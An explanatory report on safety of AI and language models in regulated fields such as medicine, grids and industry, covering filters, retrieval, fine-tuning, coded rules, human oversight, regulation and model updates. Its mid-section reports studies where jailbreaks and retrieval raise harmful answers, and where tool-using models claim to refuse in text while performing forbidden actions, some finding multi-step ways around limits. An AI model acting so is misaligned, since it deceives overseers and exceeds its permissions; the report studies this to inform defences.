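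A stricter setting might catch 99% of errors but block 10% of good answers. In 10,000 answers containing 100 errors, it would miss one error and block 990 good answers, so each additional error caught would mean blocking 198 more good answers. That may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for questions about where to find a form. Developers can use different settings for different types of question.

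Improving the model makes the filter's alarms less informative. If only 0.1% of answers are wrong, the same filter catches nine or ten errors and still blocks about 200 good answers. Reviewers who see 20 false alarms for every real one may start approving everything.

The 95% figure is uncertain. If it comes from a test with 100 wrong answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%, which would mean between 2 and 11 missed errors per 100. It is also an average over all types of error, so the five missed errors could all be omitted warnings.

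### Approved and current documents

In regulated work, the documents that a model retrieves need as much control as the model. Zhou's assistant can fail by mixing old and current procedures. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) covers protections including lists of permitted sources, labels recording where a text came from, and checks for outdated documents. When a new edition of a manual comes out, the operator should remove the old one from the search, because the two may differ by only one number.

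The accuracy of a model's answers depends heavily on finding the right passage. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested five openly available models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Without documents, the models answered 4% to 10% of ordinary questions correctly. With a document containing the answer, they got 82% to 92% right, but adding distracting documents reduced this to between 20% and 33%. Zhou therefore recommends testing separately whether the system finds the right documents and whether its answer agrees with them.

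Retrieval can also weaken refusals. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked the same models 346 harmful questions, some with relevant Wikipedia articles. Without documents, the models gave the correct harmful information in 6% to 26% of cases. With an article containing the answer, they gave it in 41% to 91%. Articles on the same topic but without the answer made some models less safe but not others.

A document can be approved as accurate and still be unsuitable for some users. A maintenance manual may explain how to bypass an interlock during repairs, and a model that can retrieve those instructions may show them to anyone who asks. The system should check the user's access rights before it searches.

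### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples from one field, as with EnergyGPT, a language model for the energy sector. A fine-tuned model can learn the field's vocabulary and preferred answer format, and its prompts can be shorter because they need fewer documents.

A single fact stored in a model's parameters is hard to find, date or withdraw. If a dose limit changes, the developer has to retrain the model and test it again. With retrieval, the operator replaces the document, and the answer can cite the new edition. Retrieval is therefore better for doses, pressure limits and other facts that change, while fine-tuning is more useful for style and vocabulary.

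Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training, even when the examples contain nothing harmful. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a medical version of Llama 2, an older Meta model. It still refused plainly harmful requests, but an automated attack succeeded 31% of the time.

Researchers repaired the medical model without retraining it. They measured the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts and took the average difference, which gives a direction associated with refusal. They then strengthened this direction in the medical model's parameters. In an early test, the attack's success rate fell to 4%. The repair targets harmful requests, so there is no reason to expect it to prevent dosing errors.

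Fine-tuning a model for a regulated field may often do only limited damage to its safeguards. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models for healthcare, law and finance. In the models that had safety training, harmful requests succeeded only 3.3 percentage points more often on average, but one model's increase in healthcare was 10.3 points. Mixing general safety examples into the training data, an obvious remedy, instead raised the success rate of harmful requests by 9.6 points on average.

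Paramkusham also found a mistake in the scoring program, which recognised refusals such as "I can't" only if they contained a straight apostrophe. One model used curly apostrophes, so the program counted many of its refusals as harmful answers, inflating the attack success rate measured for that model several times over. Other studies that detect refusals by keyword could contain the same mistake.

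The effect of fine-tuning also varies between medical models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. Developers therefore need to repeat their safety tests after fine-tuning, and the results on retrieval suggest they should also repeat them after adding documents.

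### Fixed formats and coded rules

Free text is hard for ordinary code to check, partly because "16 bar", "1.6 MPa" and "sixteen bar" all mean the same pressure. A developer can instead require separate fields for the value, the unit, the source document and its edition. Code can then convert the unit, compare the value with a limit and reject an outdated source. It can also flag missing information when a field is empty, but only if the developer included a field for that information.

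Zhang points out that a correctly formatted file can still contain an unsafe value, such as a car speed of 120 km/h in heavy rain. Zhang's Convergent AI Agent Framework (CAAF), a method for checking engineering drafts against rules, therefore tests the values themselves. It divides a design task among several model calls, each of which sees only the information it needs. It locks the values that pass before the model tries again, so the model cannot break one rule while fixing a violation of another.

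One test concerned a partly automated car travelling at 120 km/h when heavy rain cuts its sensors' range to 30 metres. The model had to choose the car's speed after five seconds, subject to two rules:

- To stop within 30 metres on the wet road, the car can go no faster than 55 km/h.
- To avoid being hit from behind, it may slow by at most 2 metres per second squared, which leaves it at 84 km/h or more.

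No speed satisfies both rules, so the correct response is to report the conflict and recommend that the driver take over. A second test used a reactor that makes a drug ingredient. The yield and purity rules together required at least 157 seconds in the reactor, but another rule allowed at most 120.

| Method | Car: conflicts found | Reactor: conflicts found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
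| Language model with a hint that the rules may conflict | 27 of 30 | 14 of 20 |
| Two language models debating | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| One language model checking another | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| CAAF with a small language model | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |

In these tests, a second language model could not replace coded rules. Giving a model access to the rules was not always enough either. Claude Haiku 4.5 could run the rule checker on the reactor task, but it kept fixing one violation and causing another until it ran out of attempts. Claude Opus 4, with extended reasoning and the same checker, found the conflict in all 20 runs, but each run cost 114 times as much as CAAF with the small model.

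A program that always reported a conflict would also score 100% on these tasks. Zhang therefore ran a version of the car task with a sensor range of 90 metres, which does have a solution, and CAAF found a valid speed in all 20 runs. The results are limited to two design problems with exact formulas, and newer models may find such conflicts unaided. CAAF also depends on its rules being correct, since it will enforce a wrong limit just as consistently.

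### Handing over when uncertain

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that a model without enough knowledge should express uncertainty or decline to answer. In regulated work, the model also needs someone to refer the question to and a clear rule for when to do so.

Ordinary code can detect some of the reasons for a handover, such as a search that finds no approved document, an empty required field, or conflicting rules. When rules conflict in the car example, CAAF offers an engineer three options: keep both rules and hand control to the driver, allow harder braking, or fit better sensors. It records the engineer's choice.

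The model's own uncertainty is harder to measure. One common method is to ask the model the same question several times and hand the task over if the answers differ. But when Zhang added irrelevant requirements to the car task, Claude Opus 4 chose 55 km/h in all 20 runs, which broke the braking rule. Because the answers agreed, this method would have accepted all of them.

### Testing for ordinary errors as well as attacks

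Zhou's framework sorts the risks of language models in regulated software into six categories, each with its own tests.

| Risk | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete facts | An answer leaves out a required step | Questions with answers checked by experts |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | A software assistant recommends a treatment | Prompts that the system should refuse or redirect |
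| Loss of privacy or security | An answer reveals a patient's name | Invented personal data planted in the documents |
| Bias | Large hospitals get fuller guidance than small ones | Pairs of questions that differ in one characteristic |
| Changes over time | Refusals weaken after a model update | A fixed set of tests, repeated after each change |
| Attacks and misuse | A prompt persuades the model to ignore its limits | Red teaming, with successful attacks added to the tests |

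The framework applies these tests to three layers: the filters and policies, the prompts and retrieval, and the surrounding application. This helps developers find the cause of an error. For example, if a user never sees a warning, retrieval may have missed the right page, or the application may have hidden part of the answer.

Zhou illustrates the framework with the clinical research assistant but has not measured whether the framework reduces errors. The framework also sets no pass marks, so two companies could run the same tests and reach different conclusions. A pass mark would need a minimum number of questions because, as with the tank's shutdown, showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. Experts have to write and check every question.

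### What a low attack success rate shows

Many published safety tests measure only the last risk in Zhou's table. Their metric is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes tests for eight sectors, among them healthcare, finance and industrial infrastructure. The infrastructure prompts cover unsafe control settings and ways to bypass interlocks and alarms. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the answers.

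Most of the 18 models with published industrial scores did well on direct requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no harmful answers in any sector. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safety training, affected models very differently. They raised Llama 3.3 70B's infrastructure score, where higher is worse, from 3.3% to 29.3%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 20% to 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score may have fallen because the jailbreak templates are well known and made the requests easier to recognise as attacks.

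The scores without jailbreaks vary in steps of 3.33 percentage points, which implies 30 prompts per sector. A model could score zero on 30 prompts and still have a true rate of almost 10%. The test also does not measure wrong answers to honest questions, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

A deployed system may also have tools that let it read records or change settings. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and infrastructure. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while using its tools to query and export the protected data. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden action in 211 of the 266 cases where it refused in its text. Adding safety instructions helped, but the six models still attempted a forbidden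 action while refusing in text in 219 cases.

The scoring was strict, since in most fields any use of a tool that handled sensitive data counted as forbidden. But *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated financial transactions. Models that followed the rules in text broke them once they had tools, and some worked out multi-step ways around the limits.

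A deployed system can also be safer than its model, because rules written in ordinary code can block a forbidden action whatever the model attempts. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, such rules reduced leaks of personal data for all six models. They also flagged 3.8% of legitimate tasks, almost twice the rate of needless blocks in the filter example. For one model they flagged 14.2%, partly because it requested more data than it needed. The models attempted forbidden actions about as often with the rules as without them, so an operator who turns the rules off for maintenance can't expect the models to be more cautious.

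## Human approval as a safeguard

Coded rules can block only the actions that someone thought to forbid. For everything else, companies often rely on a person to check what the AI proposes. How much protection this provides depends on when the person gets involved, what they can see and how long they have to decide.

### Approval, veto and review afterwards

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant for grid operators that monitors the grid for overloaded lines, suggests remedies and shows their likely effect. Nothing changes until the operator approves a remedy. The assistant produces its suggestions in less than three seconds, which leaves the operator most of the available time to decide. To use it well, the operator needs to see the state of the grid as well as the proposed remedy, and to be able to check the predicted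 effect without relying on the assistant.

With a veto, the AI announces an action and carries it out unless someone objects. The person needs the same information as for an approval, and enough time to notice the announcement, judge the action and stop it. The difference matters most when the operator doesn't respond, for example because they are on the phone. The grid then stays as it is under an approval rule, but the AI's action goes ahead under a veto rule. Approval is safer for a robot that can stand still, but when a power line is overloaded, waiting may be more dangerous than acting.

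A person can also review the AI's actions afterwards. This works however fast the AI acts, but the reviewer needs a record of what the AI did and what data it had at the time, and has to find errors before they add up to serious harm. Later review suits actions that someone can undo, such as setting a wasteful production schedule, but it can't prevent an immediate injury, such as a press crushing a worker's hand.

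Some designs call on a person only in doubtful cases. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which AI agents ran a power network and could warn the operator in advance when they had low confidence in their proposed actions. Each warning used up part of a limited attention budget, so agents could not warn all the time. However, an AI can be confident and wrong, in which case it would not ask for help. The language model in Zhang's car test, for example, chose the same unsafe speed in all 20 runs.

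### What the law expects

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and detect unexpected behaviour (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). They must also be able to override its output and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar (text reproduced by activeMind.legal), although the power grid as a whole has no safe state in which it can be halted.

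The EU AI Act's strictest human oversight rule covers remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, this is the only case in which the Act specifies how many people must provide oversight.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but having that oversight does not make a system any less high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a person's involvement counts only as evidence that the AI's task is narrow or preparatory, or that the AI improves work a person has already finished. The grid tool that flags anomalies for an operator to check is not high-risk under the draft, so Article 14 does not require its developer to ensure that the operator can check them effectively.

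The Act also mentions automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Developers must enable users to "remain aware" of it. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on developers overlooks design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can warn radiologists about the bias but cannot stop a hospital from giving them too little time per scan.

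In the United States, the possibility of human review can take software out of medical device law altogether. The current guidance is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January to replace a version only three weeks old. Software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
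- It supports a clinician's decision without directing it.
- The clinician can independently review the basis of each recommendation and so does not rely primarily on the software.

For the last condition, the FDA recommends that the software identify its inputs, include a plain-language description of how its developers built and tested it, and flag missing or unexpected patient data. Time-critical software fails this condition because there is too little time for review. For example, the FDA regulates software that recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury, but it does not intend to enforce its device rules for software that does the same for chronic low back pain. The 2022 version dealt with urgency under the third condition, but Covington considers the agency's overall approach unchanged.

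Time is a bigger factor in the American test than in the European one. But the American test is based on what the software is intended to make possible, and a clinician who could review the basis of a recommendation may not do so. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability tests.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. People follow wrong advice, or they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

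*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
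|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often. Radiologists might be even less wary of one that was nearly always right.

Language models can mislead doctors too. NEJM Clinician reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Twenty hours of training did not prevent this, so the awareness that the AI Act calls for probably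 won't either.

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews evidence, for nuclear safety specialists, on how automated advice affects people's decisions. In several clinical studies, doctors changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases. In a study across 13 US states, accurate AI raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. In a simulator, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said they would not.

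*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the four that found none all used experts on realistic work. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the problem for professionals, but the radiologists and physicians above were professionals doing familiar work. Most randomized trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out, so less is known about live consultations.

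People also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so leaving the final decision to a person lost most of the potential gain.

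### Studies in control rooms

Much less evidence comes from industry. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson et al., 2022) tested a tool that recommends responses to possible grid failures. The only participant, an experienced power engineer, often disregarded the tool and was no faster with it. The tool identified equipment by number, whereas operators use substation names, and its recommendations differed from common operating practice.

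The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses an AI tool called GridOptions in its control room to propose ways to relieve overloaded lines up to a day ahead. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who use it. The operators completed nearly all the tasks without help and rated their trust in the tool at 69 out of 100. None of the tests included poor advice, so the study cannot show whether the operators would notice bad proposals.

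*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 participants, mostly students, working with or without AI recommendations in a simulated chemical control room. The paper reports that the AI improved users' awareness of the situation. In a fuller analysis of the experiment, however, the assisted group did worse on questions about the plant during the task, although it reacted faster in two of three fault scenarios. An operator who knows less about the state of the plant is less well placed to recognise bad advice, even if they can carry out good advice quickly.

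### Can approval make an AI system safe?

The usual argument for approval is that the AI only advises, so its mistakes cannot cause harm unless a person approves them. This argument holds only if the person is alert, has independent information and has enough time.

The pressurised tank's relief valve made explosions ten times rarer. The mammogram figures can be used to make a similar calculation for human review. When given a wrong suggestion, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 45.5% of cases and a wrong one in the other 54.5%. Their review therefore reduced the errors by a factor of 1.8, compared with 1.2 for inexperienced radiologists.

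Whether a person can properly review an AI's decision depends on how much time they have. Nobody can approve a press's emergency stop within 200 milliseconds or a power line's disconnection within five milliseconds. Approving adjustments to power plants every four seconds would take 900 decisions an hour. Grid dispatch happens every five minutes, but the engineer in Wenskovitch's study needed roughly ten minutes per scenario to find and carry out a response. An operator with five minutes cannot redo the AI's work and has to rely on an automatic check, such as a simulation that tests whether the N-1 rule is met. Operators have time to properly review plans for the next day's power supply or a rover's route.

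**Alertness.** An operator who approves a schedule every five minutes makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If one schedule in 1,000 is dangerous, the operator will see one about every ten shifts. Stein warns that people who rarely encounter an error learn to accept outputs with minimal scrutiny. Improving the AI can therefore make the operator less likely to catch the errors that remain.

**Independent information.** The technician who is told 16 bar instead of 6 will notice the error only by checking the manual. People also defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Adding a second reviewer may help little. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag.

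Supporters of human approval reply that operators have knowledge that isn't in any model. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) notes that operators know the equipment and electrical behaviour in their own area very well. For instance, an operator may know that a particular switch tends to stick, even if no database records it. The engineer who ignored the recommendation tool had good reason, because its advice didn't fit normal practice. Grid regulators also want operators to have the final say.

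This is a good reason to let operators make decisions when they have time to think, but it does not make them reliable at catching rare errors. Over-reliance on AI can also erode the knowledge that makes them valuable, so *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* recommends regular training and solving problems by hand. For a hazard like the tank's, the designer should still rely on a conventional safety function to meet the failure target and treat the operator's judgement as extra protection.

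### Designs that reduce errors

Better interfaces can help people judge AI advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic-light rating will also fail if the other models make the same mistake.

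Evidence on explanations is mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups that each diagnosed the same 20 cases.

| Help from the language model | Gain over no help, in percentage points | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
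| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 2.5 (not significant) | 63% to 80% for the top diagnosis |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning performed best of the three formats, but the model was also right slightly more often in that format. The reasoning had no significant advantage in cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In the 13-state study, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from biased AI.

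The result for ranked lists casts some doubt on the GridOptions developers' expectation that showing several options will reduce over-reliance. It may not apply to GridOptions, which gives evidence for and against each option, whereas a ranked list has an obvious favourite. TenneT could find out whether this difference matters by including some bad options in a test.

Stein reports that aviation training works better when it exposes people to deliberate automation failures than when it only warns them. People who felt personally accountable also made fewer errors of both kinds, while following a procedure was less effective at preventing them.

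A plant could test its operators by adding wrong proposals to routine work, blocking those proposals from reaching the equipment, and counting how many the operators catch. Operators would have to catch about 30 in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten.

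## Model updates and outside suppliers

Safety tests show how one version of a model behaves. If the developer changes the model's parameters, the results may no longer apply, so regulators normally approve a specific version. An unchanged model can also become less accurate when its surroundings change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, a factory changes its lighting, or households install solar panels that alter the demand for electricity. Engineers call this loss of accuracy model drift.

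Drift is slow to detect because someone has to check the model's answers against the correct ones. If a model's error rate rises from 2% to 4%, the operator has to check roughly 400 answers to have an 80% chance of noticing, with about a 5% risk of a false alarm. A clinician who checks 20 answers a week would need almost five months.

Other problems are urgent from the start. If a developer discovers on Monday that its model ignores some allergy warnings, it may have a corrected version by Friday, but a regulator's review can take months. Until the review is finished, hospitals have to switch the function off or use a version with a known fault.

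### Frozen models, retraining and learning in operation

A frozen model keeps the parameters it had at approval. Engineers can reproduce its faults, and every customer has the same product, but the model cannot adapt to new conditions. With scheduled retraining, the developer trains a new version every few months and tests it before release.

A model that learns in operation adjusts its own parameters as data arrive. It adapts fastest, but there is no fixed version to test, and two machines that start out identical may behave differently after a year. It can also learn unsafe patterns from its data. For example, if workers at a press often reach in to clear jams, a detector might learn to treat a hand near the ram as normal.

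Frozen models fit the rules in every sector. The alternatives face different conditions:

| Sector | Installing a retrained version | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine (US) | Significant changes need new authorization, unless an authorized change plan covers them | Possible under a change plan |
| High-risk AI under the EU AI Act | A substantial change needs a new conformity assessment | Allowed within limits that the developer described in the original assessment |
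| Industrial safety functions | IEC 61508 requires an analysis of the change and renewed verification | TR 5469 accepts it only if the AI cannot affect the safety function |
| Nuclear plants (US) | The operator may make minor changes alone; others need the regulator's approval | Hardly practical, since each change needs the same check |
| Electricity grid (US) | The operator decides, but must authorize and record software changes to important control systems | No specific rule |
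| Spaceflight | The agency or company running the mission decides | The same |

In practice, medicine has stayed with models that cannot change in use. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the US market were "locked" in this way.

### How a change plan works

The FDA handles model updates through predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and the FDA approves them along with the device. The agency proposed these plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts, and a hypothetical product shows how they work together.

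A company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. It expects hospitals to buy new X-ray machines and wants to be able to retrain the model for those machines.

1. The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. The company will retrain the model up to twice a year with images from new types of machine.
2. The *modification protocol* covers data management, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. It also fixes the pass marks in advance. Here, a new version must find at least 92% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flag at most 10% of healthy ones. On each type of machine, it may find at most 2 percentage points fewer than the previous version. The test images come from hospitals that supplied no training images, as the FDA generally advises.
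3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will limit the risks. Retraining for new machines could make the model worse on old ones, so the company tests each type separately and keeps the previous version ready to reinstall.

A year later, the company retrains the model. The new version finds 94% of collapsed lungs overall, but on an older portable machine the figure dropped from 93% to 88%, so the company cannot release it. The company adds more images from the portable machine and retrains the model, which now finds 93% overall and 92% on the portable machine, with few enough false alarms. The company documents the results, informs users and releases the update without a new application.

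The company then wants to offer the software for children. The program and training method would stay the same, but the plan doesn't cover children and the device is authorized only for adults, so this change needs a new submission. Lowering the 92% pass mark after a failed test would also fall outside the plan. Most emergency repairs would too, because a manufacturer can only describe changes it foresees.

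The boundary can be disputed. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* (2024) criticized a draft of similar guidance for all medical devices, in which the FDA said a plan could not cover a change involving heart rhythm alarms in hospitals. According to the post, the change posed no apparent new risk and the reason for excluding it was unclear.

An updated version of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to show that the new version was non-inferior to the previous one in each patient subgroup.

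"Non-inferior" usually means no worse by more than a set margin, so small losses can add up. With a margin of 2 points, five updates in a row could lower performance for one group of patients by 10 points, even though each update passed. Comparing every version with the original as well as the previous one would prevent this. US law already has a similar rule for new devices cleared by comparison with an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before any changes under that plan.

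### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). They called this a possible "missed opportunity" and could not identify what was stopping manufacturers from using the plans.

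Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%), and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026. It dated 22 of them to 2025, which leaves at most 12 for 2024, fewer than the 15 in the first paper. The FDA's own records may partly explain the difference, since its database and its summaries of individual devices did not match for 9 of the 34.

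The radiology review also found that none of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or specified how much drift would trigger retraining. A hospital can therefore learn from them that the manufacturer is allowed to update the model, but not when it would have to do so, and a manufacturer with an approved plan could let the model drift for years.

### Why the European grace period discourages improvement

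The European Parliament and Council clarified in July 2026 that the EU AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market covers a whole type and model. A company that sells one unit before the Act's requirements take effect can keep selling identical units for years without meeting those requirements.

A significant change to the design ends the exemption, and the developer then has to meet every requirement, including the conformity assessment. It would be unfair to make companies redesign finished products for rules that did not exist when they built them, but a company that is redesigning a product anyway can take the rules into account. Without this condition, a developer could replace the entire model and keep the exemption by selling it under the same name.

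The condition also penalizes improvements. Suppose a system misses 4% of dangerous faults in a gas network, and retraining it on recent data would halve that rate. If the retraining counts as a significant change, the developer has to prepare the full documentation and assessment for the first time, whereas leaving the model alone creates no new obligations under the Act. Companies also have a reason to rush a first unit onto the market before the deadline.

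It is unclear which updates are safe to make. The regulation's explanatory text protects a system "as long as the design" stays unchanged, but the next sentences mention only significant changes. The text does not specify whether new parameters in an otherwise identical network change the design. Older systems cannot use the Act's allowance for changes described in advance, because the developer has to describe those changes in an initial conformity assessment, which these systems never had.

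Several things weaken the incentive. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A new EU product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, can make manufacturers liable for harm caused by a missing safety update. Customers may also refuse to buy an outdated model, though those who cannot measure drift may not know that it is outdated.

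### When the model belongs to someone else

Many companies build their products on a general language model from an outside supplier. The model usually runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change or withdraw it. A new version may be better on average and still break a product. For example, the new version might write "6 bar (87 psi)" in a field where the checking code expects a single number, or refuse to answer a chemist's question about chlorine that the old version answered.

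The buyer usually can't inspect the training data either, so it can't follow TR 5469's advice to check that the data cover each hazard. It also can't rule out that a model scored well on a test only because the questions were in its training data. The EU AI Act requires suppliers of general models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary will rarely show whether the data included a particular pump manual, or which edition.

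The FDA raised these problems in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not change its policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering a range of controls for changes to a device, including those that come from a model supplier. These range from requiring the manufacturer only to document the change in its quality system to requiring the FDA's authorization first. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if devices are monitored more closely afterwards. That would be risky if hospitals check only 20 answers a week.

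Another proposal is a voluntary master file. The supplier would give the FDA confidential information about its model, and device makers would refer to the file in their applications. This would help the agency, but device makers might never see the contents. They would still have to show that their devices are safe, because a master file would not authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

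### One model, many operators

Relying on one supplier also makes it more likely that many operators will lose their AI tools at the same time. If 20 grid operators each have a tool that fails on one day in 1,000, and the tools fail independently, three or more will fail on the same day about once in 2,400 years. If all 20 tools use the same hosted model and the failures come from that model, all 20 will fail together about once in three years. The average number of failures per operator is the same in both cases, but neighbouring operators can help one another only if their tools fail independently.

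*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that AI is spreading through US infrastructure faster than anyone is learning to manage the risks. A few companies receive most of the investment, and large cloud outages have already shown the danger of such concentration. AI and the power grid also depend on each other, since AI helps to manage the grid and data centres draw power from it. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails.

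Pendleton and colleagues urge governments and companies to act now by applying the resilience practices that already exist for other technologies, and argue that current investment can cover the cost. They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The argument for acting now is persuasive, because an operator that has dismissed its schedulers and removed its old software cannot quickly return to them.

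Cloud outages are an imperfect precedent for failures of a shared AI model, because everyone notices when a service stops and operators can switch to a fallback. If a shared model gives 20 operators the same plausible but wrong advice, no alarm may go off, and comparing the advice won't reveal the error because it all matches.

### What a buyer can do

A contract can require the supplier to announce changes in advance, support each version for a fixed period and report known faults. The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and technical access the developers need. But suppliers charge for such terms, and a small manufacturer has little bargaining power. Any compensation for an outage also arrives long after the event.

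Version pinning means asking the supplier for one dated version of a model instead of the latest. The product then behaves more consistently, but it keeps the old version's flaws, and the supplier may still change the filters or other software around the model. Pinning ends when the supplier retires the version. If the supplier gives six months' notice, but testing a replacement takes three months and the regulator's review then takes five, the manufacturer has no approved model for two months.

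Regression tests repeat a fixed set of questions after every change to check that what worked before still works. The total score can be misleading. Suppose the old version answers 970 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 975. The new version may have corrected 25 errors and introduced 20 others, and if those 20 concern drug doses, the update has made the product more dangerous. Testers therefore need to compare the two versions' answers one by one, which takes expert time at every update. They also have to keep the questions secret and replace some regularly, because otherwise the supplier's next model may be trained on them.

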